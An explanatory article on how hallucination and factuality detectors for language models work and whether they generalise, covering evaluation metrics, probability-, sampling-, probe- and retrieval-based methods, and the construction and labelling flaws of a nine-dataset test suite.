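# Testing whether hallucination and factuality detectors generalise: rare knowledge, long text, claim source and language

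## What factuality detectors do and what it means for one to generalise

A factuality detector scores how likely a statement is to be false. Researchers build detectors mainly for the output of language models, the programs behind chatbots, which write text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The models' false sentences are as fluent as their true ones, so style is a poor guide to whether a sentence is true. A detector can mark doubtful sentences for a human to check, or make a chatbot withhold an answer.

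A detector generalises when its scores stay useful on statements unlike those its makers used to build and test it. Published results often don't show whether a detector does this. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen detectors and listed the data on which earlier papers had evaluated each one. TriviaQA, a collection of English trivia questions, appears for nine of them. *PARALLAX* (2026), a comparison of twenty-two methods, reports that most papers use one or two benchmarks (standard test sets) and a single language model. Testing this narrow can't show whether a detector picks up real signs of error or only fits one benchmark well.

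### Claims, factuality and faithfulness

A claim, or atomic claim, is a short statement of one fact that can be true or false by itself. A sentence often contains several. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model answering that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature for novels exploring alienation and surrealism. The claim about the prize is false, because Jon Fosse won it, but Murakami does write such novels. A single verdict on the whole sentence would not show which claim is false.

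Factuality is agreement with the world, while faithfulness is agreement with a supplied text, such as an article the model has to summarise. A claim can be factual without being faithful. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) describes a news story that mentions only "Mr Juncker". The machine summary called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which was true, but nothing in the article supported the title or the first name. Annotators checked 2,838 names, dates and numbers in 800 summaries and found 441 that were true but unsupported by the article, and 421 that were unsupported and not factual. They counted items they could neither confirm nor refute as not factual, so the share of true ones may be somewhat higher. A detector that flagged all 862 as false would be wrong about half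 of them, even though all 862 were unfaithful.

An answer can also be faithful to its source but false, as when a model is given a document stating that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars and answers "Mars" when asked where they were held.

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement from a language model. Liu and colleagues recount that the word first described machine translations unrelated to their source text, and later spread to factual errors of any kind. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) reject the wider use. They judge hallucination against the model's training data and input, and reserve "factuality" for agreement with the world. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, when Paris has since hosted the Games, the answer is outdated but not a hallucination by their definition. They separate the two because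 a model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, while correcting the Olympics answer requires newer information.

The choice of definition determines which answers are labelled as errors in a test. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) brings together nine datasets in the main test suite for generalisation so far, and uses factuality as its standard. The detector has to score the truth of each claim on its own, without a source text.

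### Five families of detector

Retrieval-based checks look up evidence, for instance on the web, and judge the claim against it. Sampling-based methods put the same question to a model several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign of possible error. Probability-based methods use the probabilities a model assigns to the claim's tokens, on the assumption that errors tend to be improbable. A verbalised check asks a language model whether the claim is true. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to separate true claims from false ones.

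Each family of methods has its own weakness. A retrieval-based check can be no better than the documents it finds. Methods based on sampling or probabilities measure how confident a model is in its answer, but *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that are "confidently wrong" because they repeat falsehoods common in their training data. Sampling-based methods also need the question that produced the claim, which a sentence from a newspaper doesn't have, so Vazhentsev and colleagues left them out of their comparison.

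### Measuring a detector by hand

Most studies report ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random false claim above a random true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Five claims are enough to work it out, here with invented scores:

| Claim | Truth | Score for being false |
|---|---|---|
| Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature | false | 0.90 |
| Moby was born Richard Melville Hall | true | 0.70 |
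| Johann von Rist was a poet | true | 0.55 |
| Thomas Edison invented the telephone | false | 0.40 |
| The city of Zürich is in Switzerland | true | 0.05 |

Pairing each of the two false claims with each of the three true ones gives six pairs. The Murakami claim scores above all three true claims, which gives three correct pairs. The Edison claim scores above Zürich but below Moby and von Rist, which gives one more. Four of the six pairs are correct, so the ROC-AUC is 0.67. ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every number in the last column would not change it.

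PR-AUC measures how useful the same ranking is to someone who acts on the warnings. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the share of false claims that are flagged. PR-AUC is precision averaged over all levels of recall, calculated by moving down the list from the highest score and averaging the precision at each false claim. The two false claims here rank first and fourth, where precision is 1/1 and 2/4, so PR-AUC is 0.75. A detector that guesses has an expected PR-AUC close to the share of false claims in the data (the base rate), so the same PR-AUC can be good on one dataset and no better than guessing on another.

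Suppose a second detector ranks Moby first, then Murakami, then Edison, with the other two true claims at the bottom. It also gets four of the six pairs right, so its ROC-AUC is again 0.67. But because the false alarm is at the top of the list, its precision is 1/2 at the first false claim and 2/3 at the second, and its PR-AUC drops to 0.58. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, proved that correcting any one pair of misordered neighbours raises ROC-AUC by the same amount, but raises PR-AUC more when the pair is near the top.

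In tests by Li and colleagues, the score of SAPLMA, an early probe, varied widely between tasks. It reached a ROC-AUC of 0.93 on tool-use tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, 0.81 on average across question-answering datasets, and 0.67 on news summaries. The researchers trained it separately on part of each dataset, so these are its scores under favourable conditions. Access to a model's internals did not guarantee a better result. On the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, methods that use internal activations averaged 0.659, compared with 0.665 for those that use probabilities and 0.661 for those that use only text, though the best single probe reached 0.75.

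Even scores on the same dataset can come from different tests. RAGTruth is a collection of tasks in which a model writes from supplied documents. *PARALLAX* reports scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth for all twenty-two of its methods, which is about what guessing would give. SAPLMA scored 0.78 in the Llama 3.1 8B tests by Li and colleagues, and *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports 0.86 to 0.93, depending on which model had written the response. These figures may not conflict, because Li and colleagues had their own models write new responses to the RAGTruth tasks, whereas *Grounding Probes* scored responses by the six models in the collection. The detectors differed too.

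### In-domain and out-of-domain tests

Test data is in-domain if it resembles the detector's training data and out-of-domain if it does not. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained their probes on claims made from PopQA, a set of simple questions about people, places and works of varying fame. They kept the training entities and question templates out of the test set, so a probe could not score well by remembering names. The PopQA test set still counts as in-domain because its claims have the same form as the training claims and come from the same model. The other eight datasets are out-of-domain.

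On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe SAPLMA scored 0.89 on the PopQA test claims and 0.61 on CounterFact, a set of template sentences in which half the claims contain a deliberately swapped fact. Either the probe's training failed to carry over, or the new claims are harder for any method that relies on this model. Comparing the probe with a detector that has no training helps to separate these explanations. The verbalised check, which had only a few worked examples in its prompt, scored 0.73 on PopQA and 0.75 on CounterFact. The model evidently holds the information needed for CounterFact, so SAPLMA's drop comes mostly from what the probe learned. On X-Fact, a multilingual set, the probe MIND fell from 0.89 to 0.51, but the verbalised check also scored only 0.52, so poor transfer can't explain the whole drop.

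Another common design trains a detector on several datasets and tests it on one left out. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) did this with three datasets, and both its new method and an ordinary probe did poorly. The paper suggests this was probably because the datasets differed in both answer format and type of error. The failure is real, but it is hard to tell which difference caused it. *Grounding Probes* varies only the language model, retraining the detector without one model's responses while keeping the tasks the same. If the score on those responses then falls, the change of model is the likely cause.

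### Five changes that could break a detector

The first change is rarity. "Kwak Hee-ju plays table tennis" has the same grammar as a claim about a world-famous athlete, but a model has far less text about Kwak to learn from. Such rarely mentioned subjects make up the long tail. A probability-based method may find the true and false versions of the claim equally improbable. A probe may have a different problem. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research that found activation patterns marking whether a model recognises a name. On trivia, recognising the name probably often coincides with getting the fact right, so a probe could do well by measuring familiarity. It would then flag true claims about obscure subjects and miss false claims about famous ones.

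The answer to a trivia question usually contains one claim, but a page of biography contains dozens, some true and some false. The page has to be split into separate claims before a claim-level detector can score it. Vazhentsev and colleagues obtained the claim "He rose to international fame" from a model's text about the musician Moby. Without the surrounding sentences, it is unclear who "he" is, and the researchers filtered the claim out. The length of the training text also matters. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long text transferred well to short answers, while probes trained on short answers did worse on long text than the probes trained on it.

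The claims used to test a detector may be written by people, built from templates or generated by language models. For example, "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland" comes from a template with two slots, and the false versions differ only in the country. A detector can succeed on such data by judging how well the two names fit together. People who make false claims in public exaggerate, leave things out or misreport numbers, and their errors are rarely a single wrong word in a fixed place. Human writing is also difficult for probability-based methods because unusual phrasing lowers a sentence's probability whether or not the sentence is true.

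Even when every claim is machine-generated, the model that generates the claims can vary. If a model checks a sentence it wrote itself, such as "Moby was born Richard Melville Hall", its token probabilities reflect its own choice of words and facts. If another model wrote the sentence, the probabilities partly measure a difference in style. A probe might likewise learn one model's writing habits. However, Obeso and colleagues found that probes on one model could reliably detect hallucinations in other models' text.

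Language is the last of the five. "Die Stadt Zürich liegt in der Schweiz" states the same fact as the English template, so a detector of falsehood should give both the same score. But models learn from much more English than Tamil or Georgian, and a model may reproduce a fact in one language but not in another. In the Llama 3.1 8B tests by Li and colleagues, asking the model for its confidence gave a ROC-AUC of 0.68 on question answering and 0.51 on Belebele, a multilingual reading test. Belebele also uses multiple-choice questions, so language is not the only difference. X-Fact also differs in more than language, because people wrote its claims, which span 25 languages.

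## How the detectors compute their scores

A change of subject, length, author or language causes a detector to make errors by affecting the quantity it computes. When a language model processes a claim, it assigns a probability to each token. The model computes in successive stages called layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. Detectors use these probabilities, the hidden states or the text alone.

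### Token probabilities

Sequence probability is the simplest score. It multiplies the probabilities of a claim's n tokens y₁ … yₙ, each given the tokens before it:

P(y) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × … × P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The score for being false is 1 − P(y), where P(y) is the product of the claim's token probabilities. If a claim has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1, the product is 0.036 and the score is 0.964. Longer claims tend to score higher regardless of their content. Four tokens with probability 0.8 each give a score of 0.59, and eight give 0.83.

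Perplexity corrects for length by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities:

PPL(y) = exp( −(1/n) × [ln P(y₁) + … + ln P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁)] )

Perplexity averages over tokens, so if every token has probability 0.8, it is 1.25 at any length. But averaging makes a single error harder to detect in a longer claim. Suppose a one-token name has probability 0.01 and every other token has probability 0.9. Perplexity is then 3.4 for a claim of four tokens and only 1.4 for a claim of twenty. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues note in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) that correcting for length has worked in some experiments but has little theoretical justification.

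Mean token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability at each position. With pᵢ(w) as the probability of token w at position i, and the sum running over the whole vocabulary:

Hᵢ = −Σ pᵢ(w) ln pᵢ(w)

MTE(y) = (H₁ + … + Hₙ) / n

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates the idea with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", the model gives nearly all the probability to words like "footballer", so entropy is low. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally probable, so entropy is high and the model may well generate a wrong one.

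Entropy does not depend on which word comes next. "Lionel Messi is a footballer" and "Lionel Messi is a carpenter" have the same entropy at every position up to and including the profession. This is a serious weakness when the model being scored did not write the claim. On Cities, a dataset of template sentences such as "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland", Vazhentsev and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of 0.96 for sequence probability and 0.57 for mean token entropy with Llama 3.1 8B.

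Three other methods use attention weights, which are computed by units called attention heads and set how much each earlier token affects how the model processes the current one. Focus passes uncertainty from earlier tokens on to later ones. RAUQ selects the heads whose activity drops when the model makes errors and combines their signal with perplexity. Attention Score sums the eigenvalues of the attention matrices and uses no probabilities. It averaged 0.50 on Llama 3.1 8B, which is no better than guessing.

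### Claim-conditioned probability

A model can assign a token low probability for reasons unrelated to whether the claim is true. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) separates three kinds of uncertainty: uncertainty about what kind of fact to state next, such as a year of graduation or a field of study; about which of two words to use for the same thing; and about the fact itself. Only uncertainty about the fact itself is a sign of error.

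Claim-conditioned probability tries to isolate it. For each word, the method takes the most probable alternatives at that position and substitutes them one at a time. An entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither, then compares each new version with the original. The score for the word is a ratio:

CCP(word) = (probability of alternatives that imply the original) / (probability of alternatives that imply or contradict it)

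In an example with invented probabilities, the last word of the claim "She graduated in painting" has a probability of 0.4 for "painting", 0.2 for "art", 0.1 for "acting", 0.1 for "sculpture" and 0.2 for "1990". The entailment model should label "1990" neutral because it is a year, not a subject, so the ratio leaves it out. If the model labels "art" as having the same meaning as "painting", the ratio is their combined probability of 0.6 divided by the 0.8 total for the four remaining words. This gives 0.75, compared with the plain probability of 0.4 for "painting". The claim's score is 1 minus the product of these ratios across its words, with function words such as "in" counted as 1.

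In one generated biography of Madonna, sequence probability flagged a correct claim, while claim-conditioned probability flagged the wrong number of awards. Fadeeva and colleagues designed claim-conditioned probability for text that the model itself wrote. If the claim comes from another author, most of the probable continuations may concern another kind of fact, and the ratio is then calculated from a few small probabilities. Mistakes by the entailment model also affect the score. In tests by Vazhentsev and colleagues, the method averaged 0.70 on Llama 3.1 8B but 0.49 on Phi-4-mini, where sequence probability scored 0.66.

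### Asking the model for a verdict

The verbalised check P(True) scores how likely a claim is to be false as 1 minus the probability that the first token of the model's answer is "True". Other variants use the written answer. Vazhentsev and colleagues showed the model ten worked examples and asked for one or two sentences of explanation followed by TRUE or FALSE. They told it to count a claim as false if any part was wrong, including small errors in dates or numbers.

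The model judges the claim itself, so it doesn't matter who wrote the claim or what question it answered. But the check assumes that the model knows the relevant fact and can apply it to the wording in the prompt. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested the second assumption by adding typos to true and false statements, changing their word order, negating them or translating them into French and Spanish. With Llama 3.1 8B on simple statements, P(True) started at a ROC-AUC of at least 0.96, but it fell as the altered statements became more unusual, measured by perplexity, and it fell faster than two kinds of probe did.

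### Agreement among samples

SelfCheckGPT is a sampling-based method. From one prompt, the model writes a main response and N further samples with random variation; Manakul and colleagues used 20. A language model then compares each sentence of the main response with each sample and answers whether the sample supports it. With xₙ equal to 0 for yes, 1 for no and 0.5 for any other reply, the score is the average:

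S = (x₁ + … + x_N) / N

If 14 of the 20 samples support a sentence and six do not, the sentence scores 0.3. Other versions replace the yes-or-no question with an entailment model, or with simple statistics on which words follow which in the samples. *FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to single facts, such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure). Its simplest version scores each fact by the share of samples that lack it.

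Semantic entropy measures how far the meanings of the answers diverge. Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers to a question and put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other. The probability of a cluster c is the total for its answers, which gives

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Ten differently worded answers that all name Portugal form one cluster, with an entropy of 0. If seven answers share one meaning, two share another and one has a third, the entropy is 0.80 when each answer counts equally. The result depends on the clustering. When a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to "1998" and sometimes to "1 October 1998", the method put these in different clusters and wrongly signalled an error. Some later work clusters answers differently. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, convert answers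 to numerical vectors with a multilingual model and group those that are similar enough.

Both methods assume that errors vary from sample to sample. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, isolated the errors that do not. They drew fifteen extra samples for each wrong answer and called the error self-consistent if all of them meant the same as the original. These are their ROC-AUC results for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions:

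| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on trivia questions | 0.91 | 0.73 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the three untrained methods at detecting errors that vary, but it did little better than guessing on self-consistent errors. Larger models made fewer errors that vary, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. A second model can help because two models seldom make the same self-consistent error. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. When Tan and colleagues combined the same-dataset probe with a probe on another model's hidden states, the score rose from 0.79 to 0.87.

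### Why sampling needs the prompt

Sampling methods such as SelfCheckGPT rerun the prompt that produced a claim, so they can't be used as intended when that prompt is missing. Guessing a broad prompt, such as "Tell me about Moby" for the claim "Moby was born Richard Melville Hall", doesn't work because many samples would leave out his birth name, and SelfCheckGPT would count each omission as lack of support. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) applies sampling methods only to whole texts, because even with the right prompt, the samples may differ too much and miss some claims.

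Farquhar and colleagues found a partial workaround for long answers. A language model writes questions that the claim could answer, the original model answers each question three times, and the method computes the entropy of these answers together with the claim. On 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4, this worked better than asking the model directly.

The same procedure would be less suitable for a claim written by someone else. Suppose the claim is false and the model gives the correct answer all three times. The three answers form one cluster and the claim forms another, so the entropy is 0.56. If the model has not learned the fact and gives three different answers, none matching the claim, there are four clusters and the entropy is 1.39. A false claim would therefore look safer when the model could refute it than when the model has not learned the fact.

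### Probes on one layer

A linear probe takes a hidden state h, multiplies each of its numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

p(true) = σ(w·h + b)

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b on claims with known labels. Vazhentsev and colleagues describe SAPLMA as a linear probe on layer 16. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), the original SAPLMA was a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, and its makers tried it on five layers of the language model. Results under the name SAPLMA may therefore come from different classifiers.

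The difference-of-means probe needs almost no training. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) introduced it under the name mass-mean probe. It averages the hidden states of the true claims and of the false ones, and uses the line between the two averages:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

p(true) = σ(θ·h)

The researchers prefer this to a fitted linear probe because other properties of the claims can interfere with the fit. If another property lies partly along the direction of truth, ordinary fitting tilts the probe to cancel that property's effect. The tilt helps on data like the training set, so the researchers apply a similar correction when testing on such data, but they leave it out for other datasets.

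The researchers take the hidden state at the full stop, where information about the whole sentence appears to collect. When they used the last word instead, claims sometimes clustered by that word. For example, true and false claims ending in "China" grouped together.

A trained probe generalises only if whatever separates true from false claims in its training set also does so elsewhere. *The Geometry of Truth* uses simple, uncontroversial statements and acknowledges that it cannot use them to distinguish truth from related properties, such as being commonly believed. Probes can also fail on the negated form of a statement.

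Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered statements, so the probes did not have to transfer from the originals, but performance still fell. It fell at similar rates for a linear probe and a small neural network. This suggests that part of the loss comes from the hidden states and that a better classifier could not recover it.

Other trained methods differ mainly in what they feed to the classifier:

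- MIND averages the hidden states of all tokens.
- Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction along which a statement and its opposite lie far apart. The original version needed no labels, while Vazhentsev and colleagues trained theirs on true claims and hallucinations.
- SATRMD measures statistical distances for each token at each layer, and averages them over the tokens.
- TAD uses attention weights to carry uncertainty forward from earlier tokens.
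- UHead trains a larger add-on network that combines several measures of uncertainty.

TAD and UHead normally need the prompt and the full answer, much as sampling does, so a claim on its own differs from their usual input.

### Pooling over tokens

The evidence of an error may lie at a name in the middle of a claim, where a probe on the last token could miss it. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, let the probe learn which tokens to use. A learned vector q gives each token's hidden state hᵢ a score, and the scores become weights that add up to 1:

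αᵢ = exp(q·hᵢ) / Σₖ exp(q·hₖ)

h(pooled) = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ

If three tokens score 2, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the pooled state comes mostly from the first token. An ordinary linear probe then classifies the pooled state.

CH-Wang and colleagues built their probes to detect unfaithful statements in summaries, dialogue and restaurant descriptions. They measured success by F1, which combines precision and recall. For news summaries, a probe trained on naturally occurring errors scored 0.75 on such errors but 0.17 on errors people had inserted. Different annotation rules may explain part of this gap. Learned pooling evidently doesn't guarantee that a probe will detect a new kind of error.

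### INTRA step by step

Vazhentsev and colleagues propose INTRA (Intrinsic Truthfulness Assessment), which applies attention pooling at several layers and combines the results. Its input is the claim alone, presented as the model's reply to the instruction "Generate true statement".

1. **Pool the tokens.** At each layer l, a learned vector assigns weights to the claim's tokens, as in the formula above. The weighted sum is one hidden state for the whole claim, hₗ(y).
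2. **Classify at each layer.** A linear classifier turns that state into a probability that the claim is true, pₗ = σ(W·hₗ(y)).
3. **Put the layers on one scale.** Quantile normalisation, written q, replaces each probability according to its rank among that layer's outputs. Suppose one layer's probabilities all lie between 0.45 and 0.55, while another's run from 0.02 to 0.98. A value of 0.54 from the first layer may rank as high as 0.95 from the second, and after normalisation the two count the same.
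4. **Add up the middle layers.** A regression learns a weight βₗ for each layer and a constant b:

INTRA(y) = Σₗ βₗ × q(pₗ) + b

For Llama 3.1 8B, the sum runs over layers 11 to 22, roughly the middle third. A high result means the claim is probably true, so detecting false claims requires reversing the ranking. The researchers fit the pooling and the classifiers on one part of the PopQA training claims and the regression on the other, so the layer weights reflect how well each classifier does on claims it has not seen. But the weights still come from PopQA, and using INTRA on other data means assuming that the layers most useful on PopQA are useful there too.

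To test the choice of layers, the researchers trained INTRA on different ranges in Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives ROC-AUC on PopQA, on Companies (claims about well-known firms) and on average over all nine datasets:

| Layers | PopQA (in-domain) | Companies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.895 | 0.891 | 0.763 |
| 0–8 | 0.849 | 0.654 | 0.653 |
| 11–22 | 0.893 | 0.930 | 0.777 |
| 13–19 | 0.888 | 0.940 | 0.779 |
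| 15–17 | 0.875 | 0.941 | 0.774 |
| 16 alone | 0.872 | 0.889 | 0.744 |
| 24–32 | 0.867 | 0.705 | 0.680 |

On PopQA the earliest layers score within 0.05 of the middle ones, but on Companies they score 0.28 lower, so an in-domain test would have hidden most of the difference. The exact range of layers matters little as long as it lies in the middle, and using three layers gives most of the gain over layer 16 alone.

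That gain was 0.02 on PopQA and 0.08 on AVeriTeC, which has only 349 real-world claims written by people. CH-Wang and colleagues, who tested their probes in-domain, found no significant benefit from combining layers. Both results could hold if combining layers helps mainly on unfamiliar data, but the comparison of layer ranges covers only one model.

### Split, search and judge

A retrieval-based check of a whole answer has three steps. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims, a search finds evidence, and a judge compares each claim with the evidence. FActScore, an influential version from 2023, measures the share of an answer's claims supported by a source such as Wikipedia. Vazhentsev and colleagues started from separate claims, so they needed only the last two steps. They added the top five snippets from a Google search to the prompt of the verbalised check.

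Each step can fail on new data. If the splitter produces "He rose to international fame", the search query has no name in it. Little-known subjects may have no relevant page, and the judge may rely on a snippet about someone else with the same name.

If the task is to check faithfulness, the source is already there and no search is necessary. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, cut the source into passages of five different sizes and compare every passage k with every claim c, using an entailment model:

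Score(c) = maxₖ P(k implies c) − maxₖ P(k contradicts c)

A claim with support of 0.9 and contradiction of 0.2 scores 0.7. If no passage contains information about the claim, both values are low and the score is near 0, which marks the claim as unsupported but not contradicted. The method flags the whole answer if any claim scores 0 or less. This rule suits an audit, but it makes wrong flags more likely for long answers. If each faithful claim had an independent 5% chance of being wrongly flagged, a faithful answer with twenty claims would have a 64% chance of being flagged.

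### Running times

Vazhentsev and colleagues timed the methods on PopQA claims with Ministral 8B, processing one claim at a time on an A100, a data-centre graphics chip:

| Method | Average time per claim |
|---|---|
| Sequence probability, perplexity | 30 ms |
| SAPLMA, MIND, SATRMD | 31 ms |
| RAUQ | 33 ms |
| Attention Score | 40 ms |
| TAD | 45 ms |
| INTRA | 56 ms |
| Attention-pooling probe | 67 ms |
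| Mean token entropy | 84 ms |
| Verbalised check | 250 ms |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 563 ms |
| Verbalised check with search | 950 ms |

The fast methods pass each claim through the language model once. A verbalised check is slower because it writes out its explanation token by token, and claim-conditioned probability is slower because it calls the entailment model repeatedly. A thousand claims would take INTRA about one minute, the verbalised check about four and the check with search about sixteen. Despite the extra time, the check with search ranked claims no better overall than INTRA on Llama 3.1 8B, where both had an average ROC-AUC of 0.78.

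These times do not include splitting long answers into claims, or the labelling and training that a probe needs beforehand. INTRA also needs access to hidden states, which many commercial models do not offer. A verbalised check, with or without search, works with any model that returns text.

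## How a generalisation test suite is built

A test of generalisation needs labelled claims that differ from a detector's training data in known ways. Vazhentsev and colleagues took seven existing collections of claims and made two more by having Llama 3.1 8B answer existing questions. The names of these two begin with AC, for "atomic claim". The table shows how many claims remained in each dataset after filtering for unclear wording.

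| Dataset | Author of the claims | Claims kept | Source of the labels | Shift it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-PopQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 5,494 of 6,974 | match with a database | rare subjects (in-domain for most probes) |
| AC-WH | Llama 3.1 8B | 36,427 of 46,605 | Llama 3.1 70B with web pages | long answers, rare subjects |
| UHead | Mistral 7B | 921 of 2,057 | GPT-4o | another model's claims, long answers |
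| Common Claims | GPT-3 | all 4,450 | people | another model's claims |
| AVeriTeC | people | 349 of 424 | people | human-written claims |
| X-Fact | people | 1,131 of 2,315 | professional fact-checkers | 25 languages |
| Cities | template | all 1,496 | known from construction | template claims |
| Companies | template | all 1,200 | known from construction | template claims |
| CounterFact | template | all 1,200 | known from construction | template claims |

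The suite's main score is a plain average over the nine datasets, so every dataset has equal weight regardless of size. AC-WH supplies 69% of the claims, but each claim in AVeriTeC counts about 100 times as much as one in AC-WH.

Some datasets only loosely match the condition they are meant to test. The subjects of AC-WH come from *WildHallucinations*, for which Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) extracted 7,917 names from real chatbot conversations and asked language models for a paragraph about each. Vazhentsev and colleagues treat these subjects as rare and state that they are not found in Wikipedia. However, Zhao and colleagues found that only 52% of the names lacked a Wikipedia page, and the others include Nigeria, the Vietnam War and the Boston Celtics. A good score on AC-WH is therefore weaker evidence about rare subjects than it seems.

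### From a question to a labelled claim

AC-PopQA starts from the questions in PopQA, which *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced. Its makers drew facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. They wrote one question template for each of 16 relations, and used monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page as a measure of its popularity. An example from Vazhentsev and colleagues shows how a question becomes a claim:

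1. **Ask.** The template "What sport does [subject] play?" gives the question "What sport does Kwak Hee-ju play?"
2. **Answer.** Llama 3.1 8B replies "Table Tennis".
3. **Label.** The answer counts as correct if it contains the answer on record. Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, call this rule In-Accuracy. If the database gives football as Kwak's sport, the answer is wrong.
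4. **Rewrite.** Llama 3.1 70B turns the question and answer into the sentence "Kwak Hee-ju plays table tennis", which keeps the label from the previous step.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues prefer this rule to an exact match because it allows different phrasings. For example, the reply "Kwak plays football" counts as correct if the recorded answer is "football".

But the rule can mark true claims as false. *When Not to Trust Language Models* used nearly the same rule for PopQA and includes examples of answers the rule marked wrong. One model correctly named Elizabeth Avellan as a producer of the film *The Faculty*, but the recorded answer was Robert Rodriguez. Another answer called Michael Shelley an applied mathematician, which is true of one person with that name, but the question was about a singer-songwriter. The rule can also mark false claims as true, because an answer naming both football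 and table tennis would count as correct if either was on record.

### Labels from language models

For AC-WH, Llama 3.1 8B writes a long answer about each subject, and the researchers split it into claims. Llama 3.1 70B then compares each claim with web pages collected by Zhao and colleagues, about six per subject on average. A true claim is labelled "false" if none of these pages supports it. This is probably more common for obscure subjects, because less is written about them, so some of a detector's apparent errors on rare subjects may be errors in the labels.

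The UHead claims come from Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, who also built the detector of the same name. They had Mistral 7B write about famous people, places and works. GPT-4o split the text into claims and labelled each one as supported, unsupported or unknown, first reasoning about the claim and then giving a one-word verdict. (The suite's paper names Gemma, a Google model, as the one that split the text, so it may have used a different version of the data.)

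The labelling procedure that Shelmanov and colleagues describe has no search step, so the labels depend on GPT-4o's internal knowledge. In the tests by Vazhentsev and colleagues, GPT-4.1, a related model from the same company, reached a ROC-AUC of 0.87 on UHead, its best result outside the template datasets. If the two models make some of the same factual errors, GPT-4.1's score counts those errors as correct detections.

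### The filter for self-contained claims

Vazhentsev and colleagues used Llama 3.3 to filter out claims that were unclear without the surrounding text. They asked it to mark each claim as good or bad, ignoring whether the claim was true. A good claim names its subject and couldn't reasonably apply to anything else. "Moby was born Richard Melville Hall" passed, but "The album *Play* came out in 1999" failed because it doesn't name the artist and several albums could have that title.

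The filter cut the suite from 66,721 claims to 52,668, a loss of 21%. The researchers didn't filter the template datasets or Common Claims because they considered those claims already complete. Of the five datasets they did filter, AVeriTeC lost 18% of its claims, the two AC datasets about 21% each, X-Fact 51% and UHead 55%.

Long answers alone can't explain the loss of claims in UHead, because the claims in AC-WH also come from long answers. The two sets may have come from different splitting procedures, one of which more often replaced "he" or "the album" with a name. If so, the filter mainly removed poorly split claims, and the remaining UHead claims are a fairer test of a detector but a worse test of a complete system, which has to split long answers itself and can't discard half of the claims.

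The filter probably also changed the kind of claim in X-Fact. *X-FACT* (Gupta and Srikumar, 2021) takes its claims from fact-checking websites. One example is a Brazilian politician's statement that "today, we have Social Security expenses representing 57% of the budget". This is typical of what fact-checkers examine, but it fails the suite's rule because it names no country or date. Removing such statements makes the dataset more like an encyclopedia and less like political debate.

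The filter leaves X-Fact with 1,131 claims in 25 languages, about 45 per language, and Vazhentsev and colleagues considered only five languages to have enough claims for separate results. The filter may also have changed the share of false claims. Vague statements such as "He rose to international fame" are hard to get wrong, so if the filter discarded many of them, the remaining claims are false more often than the originals.

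### Why the probes train on one dataset

Training the probes on the same part of AC-PopQA makes the comparison between them fair and keeps the other eight datasets out of their training data. Vazhentsev and colleagues gave the training and test parts a similar mix of popular and obscure subjects, but the two parts share no entities or question templates.

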